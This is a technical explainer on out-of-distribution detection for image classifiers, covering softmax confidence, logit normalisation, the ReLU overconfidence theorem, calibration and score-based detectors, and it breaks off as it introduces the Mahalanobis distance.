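# Detecting Novel Concepts with Contrastively Trained Representations

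## Recognising inputs from classes a model was never taught

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model was trained to distinguish. An image classifier learns from labelled examples and then assigns every new picture to one class on a fixed list. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its output has one entry for each of the three classes and none for "something else", so it labels every dog as an airplane, a cat or a truck.

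This network's known classes are airplanes, cats and trucks, and a picture of any of them is an in-distribution (ID) input. Dogs are an unseen class, or novel concept. Most of the field uses "out of distribution" for inputs from unseen classes, though the term literally covers any input from a different source than the training data. A detector flags the picture of a dog so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person, but it does not supply the right label.

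Recognising an input from an untaught class matters most when someone would otherwise act on the model's answer. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned that classifiers often "fail silently", assigning a high probability to a wrong answer so that nobody has a reason to check it. They gave medical diagnosis as an example. Some classifiers identify tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA. A sample of a tumour type missing from the training data may, in rare instances, receive a high-confidence prediction, which *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes as a particularly dangerous failure in diagnostics.

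An autonomous vehicle may act on a label without a person checking it first. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. Having a person involved doesn't guarantee that a mistake will be caught, either. Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) describes a case in Baltimore in October 2025 in which a surveillance system mistook a crisp bag in a student's pocket for a gun, and police arrived, drew their weapons and handcuffed the student. That mistake may not have involved an unseen class, but it shows how quickly people can act on a wrong answer.

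### From a picture to class probabilities

A neural-network classifier works in two stages, and detectors draw on both. First an encoder turns the picture x into a list of numbers, its features (also known as its embedding), often several hundred or a few thousand of them. Write this list as z. A final layer then computes one raw number, the logit, for each class k:

f_k = w_k · z + b_k

Here w_k is a list of learned weights for class k, b_k is a learned constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

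p_k = exp(f_k / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

The sum runs over all known classes. T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary training.

Suppose a picture of a dog produces the logits 1.0 for airplane, 4.0 for cat and 0.5 for truck. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6 and 1.6, which add up to 59.0, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 59.0, or 0.93. This largest probability is the softmax confidence. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so with T = 10 the same logits give "cat" only 0.41. The three probabilities add up to one at any temperature, so they can be split between cat and truck, but none can be assigned to "neither". The 0.93 means that the picture fits "cat" far better than it fits "airplane" or "truck", which may be true of a dog.

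Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture with correct class y is

L = −ln p_y

If the network gives a cat picture a cat probability of 0.5, the loss for that picture is 0.69; at 0.93, the loss is 0.07. Training adjusts the encoder and the final layer together to lower the average loss over the training pictures. Those pictures all show known classes, so the loss doesn't depend on how the network handles a picture from an untaught class, such as a dog.

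Some detectors bypass the probabilities and compare features directly, for which they need a measure of closeness. A common one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5, it is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Dividing each vector by its own length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which have length one and keep their directions. For vectors of unit length the plain product u · v already equals the cosine, and the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), here 0.08. Ranking neighbours by angle or by distance then gives the same order. Contrastive training, which pulls matching items together in feature space and pushes others apart, usually works with vectors of unit length.

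### New classes and new appearances

New data can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, the class itself is new, as with the dog. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the class stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Formally, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs p(x) but not the probability p(y|x) of each label given the input.

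A detector should reject inputs from new classes (semantic shift) but keep inputs from known classes that look different from the training data (covariate shift). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier trained to recognise dogs should still recognise a blurry one, so a detector that rejects the blurry picture discards an answer the classifier ought to get right. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) accepts that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, rejecting anything that deviates from the training data can be reasonable, even when it belongs to a known class. But it describes detecting covariate shift as controversial and treats detecting semantic shift as the main task.

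Unseen classes also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. For the network in the example, dogs are near-OOD because they share fur, ears and four legs with cats, while pictures of handwritten digits would be far-OOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still organises its tests around this division. The division is hard to draw for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because almost anything resembles one of its 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the test sets for ImageNet by how difficult they were for detectors, so it follows from the definition that detectors do worse on the near group.

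Several older research fields overlap with OOD detection. Open-set recognition poses the same problem for classifiers, but its tests usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unseen, while OOD tests use other datasets as well. Novelty detection involves deciding only whether an input is new, not telling the known classes apart. Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group and may also cover changes in appearance, such as a defect in a manufactured part. The use of these terms varies. For example, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) restricts novelty detection to one known class, while Yang and colleagues allow several.

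Models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text, have changed what "unseen" means. CLIP's training data was so broad that it very likely included dogs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the class names the user supplies. A dog is then OOD if the user left "dog" off the list, regardless of what CLIP learned about dogs. The survey found no work at leading venues, up to June 2024, that applied such models to open-set recognition under that name, and concluded that the field had merged into OOD detection.

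### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector gives each input x a detection score S(x), which is higher for inputs that look more like a known class. It accepts x if S(x) exceeds a threshold λ and rejects it otherwise. The simplest such score is softmax confidence. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector would reject the dog from the worked example, whose confidence was 0.93, but it would also reject every cat that scored below 0.95.

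The right threshold depends on how serious one error is relative to the other, and researchers prefer to compare scores without deciding that first. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because if one input in a hundred comes from an unseen class, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of known-class inputs the detector accepts against the share of unseen-class inputs it accepts. The area under it equals the probability that a random known-class input scores above a random unseen-class input.

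Suppose three known-class pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unseen-class pictures score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each known-class picture with each unseen-class one gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the known-class picture scores higher. The pictures at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore both unseen-class ones, which makes four pairs in the right order. The picture at 0.6 outscores 0.3 but not 0.7, which adds a fifth. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, here 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

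The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of unseen-class inputs the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. The small example has only three known-class pictures, so reaching 95% means accepting all three, which puts the threshold just below 0.6. The detector then accepts the unseen-class picture that scored 0.7 and rejects the one that scored 0.3, so the FPR95 is 0.5.

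The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested softmax confidence on a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Against cropped images from other classes, the AUROC was 0.953, close to the perfect score of 1. But the FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that the detector accepted about a third of the images from other classes when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

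Neither measure accounts for how rare inputs from unseen classes are in practice. For example, if 100 of 10,000 pictures show unseen classes, a detector with an FPR95 of 35% accepts 35 of those 100 and rejects 65. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 pictures of known classes, or 5%. Only about one in nine rejected pictures therefore shows an unseen class.

Comparing published FPR95 figures can mislead, because papers differ on which inputs count as positives. Liang and colleagues use known-class inputs, as does the definition of FPR95 above, while Zhang and colleagues use unseen-class inputs. The AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the positives and negatives and reversing the sign of the score leaves the same pairs correctly ordered. FPR95 changes, because under the second convention it is the share of known-class inputs the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unseen-class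 ones.

### From fooling images to a baseline

Modern interest in the problem owes much to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images. Over thousands of rounds, they altered images at random, had a trained network classify the results, and kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. This produced abstract patterns that no person would take for the object, although they had expected recognisable pictures. On AlexNet, an influential early network for ImageNet, the median confidence for such patterns across the 1,000 classes was 88%. Images evolved pixel by pixel, which look like television static, had a median of only 22%, though they reached 99% or more for 45 classes. Static fooled a network for handwritten digits far more easily, reaching 99.99% confidence for every digit in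 under 50 rounds.

One remedy was to add a class for fooling images and retrain the model. On ImageNet, this lowered the model's median confidence in such images from 88% to 12%. It didn't help on the digits, where the search still found new fooling images with 99.99% confidence after 15 cycles of retraining.

Later networks still have this problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two newer designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. With the original search effort, the median confidence for static was 26% on AlexNet and 29% on ResNet-50, but 95% on ViT-B/16, the most recent of the three. With a longer search, the median was about 80% or more on all three networks.

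Images like these are a worst case, because someone optimised them to produce high confidence. They show that a network can be nearly certain about a picture unlike anything in its training data, but not how often this happens with inputs nobody designed to fool it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested such inputs by feeding random noise to a digit classifier, and found an average softmax confidence of 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so confidence could still separate digits from noise, with an AUROC of 0.90. The confidence was useless as a probability that the answer was right, but still useful for comparing inputs.

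The same held for photographs. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave pictures of scenes, which belong to none of its classes, an average confidence of 72%, and the AUROC was 0.95. Results on text varied more. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested it on the 5 they had left out, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. Two similar tests on news stories gave 0.92 and 0.95.

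Hendrycks and Gimpel offered softmax confidence as a baseline for others to beat. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2017, the year to which Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection". Hundreds of papers have followed, many proposing new scores. Li and colleagues nevertheless judged in 2025 that simple scores such as softmax confidence remain highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

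## How a classifier's output layer becomes confident about unfamiliar inputs

Softmax divides probability among the known classes only, so one of them can receive most of it even when the input belongs to none of them. Suppose a classifier trained on cats, trucks and airplanes is given a picture of a dog, and its logits are 4 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane. Its confidence in "cat" is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 0.94.

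Only the differences between the logits affect this result. If c is the class with the largest logit, the softmax confidence is

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−(f_c − f_j)))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 have the same gaps as 4, 1 and 0, so they also give 0.94. A picture that matches every class poorly can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches a class well, as long as one class is ahead by the same margin. Energy scores, which some detectors use instead, keep the overall level of the logits.

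A network is highly confident only when its largest logit exceeds the others by a few units, and ordinary training tends to widen that gap. The closed list of classes doesn't make the network confident by itself. With three classes, for example, equal logits give each class a probability of 1/3, the lowest confidence possible.

### How training enlarges the logits

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, traced the large gaps to the cross-entropy loss. They treated the logits as a vector f with length ‖f‖ and a direction. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 lengthens the vector without changing its direction. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class doesn't change, but its probability goes up.

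If a network gives a cat picture the logits 4, 1 and 0, with the 4 for "cat", it classifies the picture correctly with a confidence of 0.94 and a loss of −ln 0.94, or about 0.07. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003 without changing the classification. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits long after the network classifies the training pictures correctly.

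The same weights compute the logits for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the growth in logits during training carries over to unseen classes. Wei and colleagues tracked the average length of the logit vector while training a network on CIFAR-10. The average rose to 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and to 10.9 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their own length before computing the loss:

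L = −ln [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_j exp(f_j / (τ‖f‖)) ]

Here y is the correct class and τ is a fixed number, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The vectors (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) point the same way, so they now have the same loss. Training can lower the loss only by turning the vector towards the correct class. The value of τ has to be small because larger values raise the lowest possible loss. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss stays above about 0.80 even for a perfect direction, which can make training difficult.

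At test time the detector uses the ordinary softmax confidence, without dividing the logit vector by its length, so the length helps to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. After LogitNorm training, the average length was 1.48 for familiar CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for unfamiliar house numbers, a much larger ratio than with standard training. A short vector gives nearly even probabilities. In one example, a standard network had a confidence of 1.0 for both an image from a known class and one from an unseen class. With LogitNorm, the confidences were 0.66 and 0.14. The second is close to 0.1, which an even split among ten classes would give.

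Making the logits small does not have this effect. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on their length to the usual loss, the averages fell to 1.90 and 1.74, so the two kinds of input remained close together. The FPR95, averaged over six test sets, rose from 49.5% to 57.6% with the penalty but fell to 15.7% with LogitNorm. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, LogitNorm lowered the FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

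Those six test sets contain textures, house numbers and scenes, none of which look much like the objects in CIFAR. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tests the method on unseen classes that resemble the known ones. It uses the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, where the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which both show specific objects. The far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenes. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence. ImageNet-1K contains all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of them.

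| Known classes | Near-OOD, standard training | Near-OOD, LogitNorm | Far-OOD, standard training | Far-OOD, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.907 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.901 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.852 | 0.915 |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection in all four cases, but near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points on the three smaller sets. Ding and colleagues found that the features of a LogitNorm network vary along only a few directions, which leaves less information for separating similar classes. Their version divides the logits by the average distance from the input's features to the decision boundaries, the surfaces where two classes have equal logits. On ImageNet-1K, it scored 0.769 for near-OOD and 0.932 for far-OOD,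 both better than standard training. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.797 for near-OOD, still slightly below standard training. Logit growth therefore seems to account for much of the misplaced confidence in pictures unlike the known classes, but less of it when the unseen class is similar to them.

### Confidence far from the training data

Even if the logits stay moderate on ordinary images, they can grow without limit elsewhere. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network computes one affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

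f(x) = Vx + a

The points where units switch on or off divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a. This makes the network a piecewise affine function. It remains one with convolutions, average pooling or max pooling, so the result covers many standard image classifiers.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Write v_k for the row of V that belongs to class k. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

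f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed. If class k has the largest value of v_k · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax confidence tends to 1.

The proof requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. If two classes had identical rows, the gap between their logits would stay constant along the ray, and if those logits were the largest, neither class could reach a probability of 1. Hein and colleagues considered identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant. Two different rows can still make their logits change at the same rate in particular directions, so the theorem holds for "almost any" x, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume.

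The effect is easiest to see in a network whose offsets (the constants added in each layer) are all zero. Tripling the input then triples the output of every layer, so the dog's logits go from 4, 1 and 0 to 12, 3 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" rises from 0.94 to 0.9999. A higher temperature doesn't prevent this, because if the logits are divided by 10, an α ten times as large produces the same confidence.

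Not every classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the logits depend on the distance from x to each training point x_i:

f_k(x) = Σ_i α_ki exp(−γ ‖x − x_i‖²)

The α_ki are learned weights and γ sets how quickly a training point's influence fades. Far from all the training points every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that each probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

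r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For three classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of about 2.4 is enough to bring every probability within 0.01 of 1/3. They called it a very important open problem to obtain a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

### What the theorem leaves out

The ReLU theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values lie in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Tripling the pixel values of a bright picture takes it outside that range. A photograph of a dog has pixel values much like those of a cat photograph, so it isn't far away in the theorem's sense, and the theorem can't be used to predict how confident the network will be about it.

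Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a factor α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each network's confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of them. It is therefore easy to construct valid images that produce misplaced high confidence, though these images were noise, not photographs.

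The theorem also does not cover every modern architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues pointed out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. The confidence then can't get arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still be high. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, and its median confidence on evolved static was 95% in the experiments by Gupta, Adami and Dolson.

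### Training on noise and adding a class

Hein and colleagues also tested a remedy for images. They filled half of each training batch with blurred noise images, made from random pixels or scrambled training images. For these images they added a loss term that grows with the largest class probability, so training pushes the probabilities towards an even split. A stronger version changes each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3 to search for the variant with the highest confidence, then trains on that variant. The table shows the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

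| Input | Standard training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both versions removed the network's confidence on plain noise, but only the stronger one still worked when the noise was altered to raise the confidence again. Detection of house numbers also improved a great deal. Neither version made any real difference on CIFAR-100, whose pictures show objects, as CIFAR-10's do. The AUROC there was 0.856 with standard training and 0.852 with the stronger version. Training a network to be unsure about noise evidently doesn't make it unsure about a new kind of object.

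Such training also does not remove the effect the theorem describes. The stronger version raised the median α from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but the median stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

Rashid and colleagues obtained a guarantee by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, with a logit that eventually outgrows all the others:

f_extra = w · z² + b

Here z² is the vector of squared features, and every weight in w is positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, but the extra class's logit grows with their square. If the features become 100 times as large, the ordinary logits grow by a factor of about 100 and the extra logit by about 10,000. Under nearly the same conditions as in the ReLU theorem, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost every ray. The extra class also needs training examples, and Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 assorted images from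 outside the known classes.

Networks with the extra class, which uses squared features, had an FPR95 of 0% on noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000, while standard networks had between 99.4% and 100%. On six more realistic test sets, the extra class lowered the average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from 51.1% to 6.0%. But an ordinary "none of these" class, without the squared features, reached 5.7% after training on the same additional images. For CIFAR-100, the average was 25.9% with the squared features and 27.5% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. The squared features solve the problem of distant inputs, but the gain on realistic images comes mostly from training on examples of what to reject.

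### Why calibration does not solve detection

An obvious response to overconfidence is to calibrate the classifier, which means making its confidence match how often it is right. Among pictures labeled with a confidence of 0.8, for example, a calibrated classifier gets 80% right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

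A common correction is temperature scaling, which chooses one value of T for the softmax after training, using held-out pictures of known classes. It needs no retraining and never changes the predicted class. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) credits Guo and colleagues (2017) with showing how well this simple method works.

But every picture used to choose the temperature T belongs to one of the network's classes. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) notes that calibration on such data need not affect how confidence changes on inputs from another distribution. In its experiments, temperature scaling improved the AUROC of softmax confidence by at most 1%. No temperature can calibrate the network's confidence on a dog, either. Every label the network can give is wrong, so the right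 confidence would be zero, but softmax confidence with three classes can't go below 1/3.

Detection depends on how inputs rank by confidence, and using one temperature for all inputs often barely changes that ranking. With two known classes it never does, because confidence depends only on the gap between their logits, but with three or more it can. Suppose a picture of a truck gets the logits 5 for truck, 3 for airplane and −5 for cat. At T = 1 its confidence is 0.88, below the dog's 0.94, because airplane is a close second. At T = 10 the truck correctly ranks higher, with 0.46 against the dog's 0.41. At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the gap to the closest competitor, whereas at a high one it reflects the average gap to all the other classes, which is 6 for the truck and 3.5 for the dog.

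Liang and colleagues used this in their detector. They observed that known-class images often resemble one or two other known classes and differ sharply from the rest, as the truck does here. They chose T from values between 1 and 1,000 to minimise the FPR95 on held-out images, including some from the unseen classes. High values worked best, but raising T above about 100 brought little further gain. At T = 1,000, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of nearly 0.1, so the confidence is useful only for ranking inputs.

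LogitNorm also shows that a network can be badly calibrated and still detect unseen classes well. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.2% for the standard network and 67% for the LogitNorm network, which was by far the better detector. The LogitNorm network's labels were right about 95% of the time, but its short logit vectors gave much lower confidences. Temperature scaling then reduced the calibration error to 0.7% for the standard network and 0.4% for LogitNorm. LogitNorm works partly because it acts as a temperature that varies by input. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) likewise identifies scaling that varies by input as the crucial difference between its detector and temperature scaling.

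### When confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax confidence has some value for detection, despite the arguments so far. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) noted in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that it typically reaches an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, and that methods designed to measure uncertainty usually improve on this by only 0.01 to 0.05. They gave two reasons why confidence is often lower on unfamiliar images.

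Training gives the classes' weight vectors in the final layer similar lengths and spreads them out roughly evenly. With K classes, the cosine between any two vectors is about −1/(K − 1), so with three classes the vectors are about 120 degrees apart. The features of each known class gather around the direction of its weight vector, which leaves a large area between the classes where confidence is low. To test whether this arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit, with the final weights either fixed in various arrangements or free to adjust. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but confidence separated the digits from pictures of clothing well only when the weights were evenly spread or free to adjust.

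The other reason is that a deep network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to features that distinguish the known classes, and an unrelated picture usually contains few of them, or contains them in unusual combinations. The feature vector z is then shorter, or points less clearly towards any one class. Pearce and colleagues summarised both effects in a simplified formula, which assumes evenly spread weight vectors of length one and treats all the classes except the leading one alike:

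p_c = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + m)))

Here m is the cosine between z and the weight vector of the leading class. With three classes, a feature vector of length 6 that is aligned with one class's weight vector (m = 1) gives a confidence of 0.9998. Shortening it to length 2 lowers the confidence to 0.91, and then turning it until m = 0.5 lowers the confidence to 0.79.

They also searched for exceptions by brute force. After training a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, they fed it about 100 million random patterns and looked at the ones it classified with the highest confidence. These patterns were noisy, but all had features resembling those of the digits.

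In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) later found a similar tendency across eight image and text datasets. As inputs moved further from the training data, predictions drifted towards the best guess the network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, this guess gives each class its share of the training data, or 1/K if all K classes are equally common. In the networks they examined closely, the signal from unfamiliar inputs shrank from layer to layer, until the learned offsets determined most of the output. Their experiments mostly concern covariate shift, such as rotated digits or sketches of known objects, so they are only indirect evidence about unseen classes. There were also exceptions, including images altered to mislead the network.

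These findings are consistent with the ReLU theorem because "far from the training data" means different things in the two cases. Hein and colleagues made the input larger, which eventually makes the features larger too. Pearce and colleagues used unrelated pictures within the normal pixel range, where the features that drive the logits tend to be weak. They argued that the familiar two-dimensional diagrams of overconfident networks are misleading because two input numbers leave little to filter out, and enlarging the input is the most obvious way to make it unusual. Pearce and colleagues' account is more relevant to ordinary photographs, while the theorem matters for unbounded inputs, such as some sensor readings. Neither account implies that a classifier is safe from images optimised for high confidence.

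Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much different causes contribute to the remaining failures of softmax confidence. They trained a network on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They scored each input in two ways, by its softmax probabilities and by how common its features were in the training data. The average AUROC was 0.884 for the softmax score and 0.926 for the feature score. They attributed the difference of 4.2 percentage points to the output layer, either because it gave unfamiliar features high confidence or because some known images were ambiguous. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, the gap between 0.926 and a perfect score of 1, to known and unfamiliar images that produce the same features.

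This division depends on how well the second score captures the training data, since any flaw in it counts as overlap. It also varied by dataset. For a network trained on clothing pictures, the output layer accounted for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5, while for CIFAR-100 the output layer accounted for 2.0 and overlap for 17.5. Both kinds of failure almost disappeared in a network that was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. But the new datasets, which included satellite images, pets and flowers, had little in common, so this was an easier test than telling dogs from cats.

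Overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs limits any method that uses only the final features. If a picture of a dog produces exactly the same features as a picture of a cat, perhaps because the encoder never learned what distinguishes them, the two pictures also have the same logits, and changing the temperature or adding an extra class cannot separate them.

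## Scores that turn a trained model into a detector

No score can separate two inputs with identical features, but most unseen inputs differ at least slightly from the known ones, and the choice of score determines which differences count. The scores below are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after the network is trained, so they don't change its labels or accuracy. Some use only the logits, some use only the features, and one, ViM, uses both.

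### Scores from the logits

The baseline is softmax confidence, also known as maximum softmax probability:

S_softmax = max_k p_k

It is low when no known class is clearly ahead of the others. The same formula applied to CLIP's image-text similarities goes by the name of maximum concept matching. As the previous section showed, softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it misses inputs that match every class poorly but one class a little less poorly. Two other scores keep the overall level of the logits. Maximum logit takes the largest logit as it is, and the energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

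S_logit = max_k f_k

S_energy = ln Σ_k exp(f_k)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy with a minus sign, so familiar inputs have low energy. The formula above is the negative of this energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
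| 14, 11, 10 | 0.94 | 14 | 14.07 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.33 | 4 | 5.10 |

Softmax confidence is the same for the first two inputs, while maximum logit and energy each differ by 10 between them. The third row shows how maximum logit and energy differ. Energy counts every class that matches, so an input that fits three classes equally well scores higher than one that fits a single class to the same degree. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln K for K classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

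The three scores are closely related:

ln S_softmax = S_logit − S_energy

For the first row, the maximum logit minus the energy score is 4 − 4.066 = −0.066, which is the logarithm of the softmax confidence, 0.936. Liu and colleagues point out that the maximum logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for known classes, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the information that would help a detector. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

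On a CIFAR-10 network, switching from softmax confidence to energy lowered the average FPR95 over six test sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the house-number and texture sets. So most of the gain was at the one threshold that FPR95 measures.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is better founded than softmax confidence because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this alignment. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy score by that number but doesn't change its softmax probabilities or the cross-entropy loss. The loss therefore doesn't fix the level of the logits, and whether that level is informative depends on the network.

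The number of classes also affects which score works better. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and a picture that fits two of them equally well can have a high maximum logit, but its softmax confidence can't exceed 0.5. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the two scores often perform similarly on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, while maximum logit can be substantially better on ImageNet.

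LogitGap, a newer score, is the average difference between the largest logit and the others. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) observed in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that known-class images tend to have a higher maximum logit and lower remaining logits than images from unseen classes, even when the average logit is similar. Like softmax confidence, LogitGap depends only on the differences between logits, so it is 3.5 for both (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10). But it doesn't flatten out near 1 as the gaps grow. With many classes, the score uses only the largest logits, because those of the least likely classes add mostly noise.

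### Distance to the class means

Feature scores skip the final layer and compare the features z of a new input with those of the training data. The oldest common choice, which Li and colleagues credit to Lee and colleagues (2018), is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

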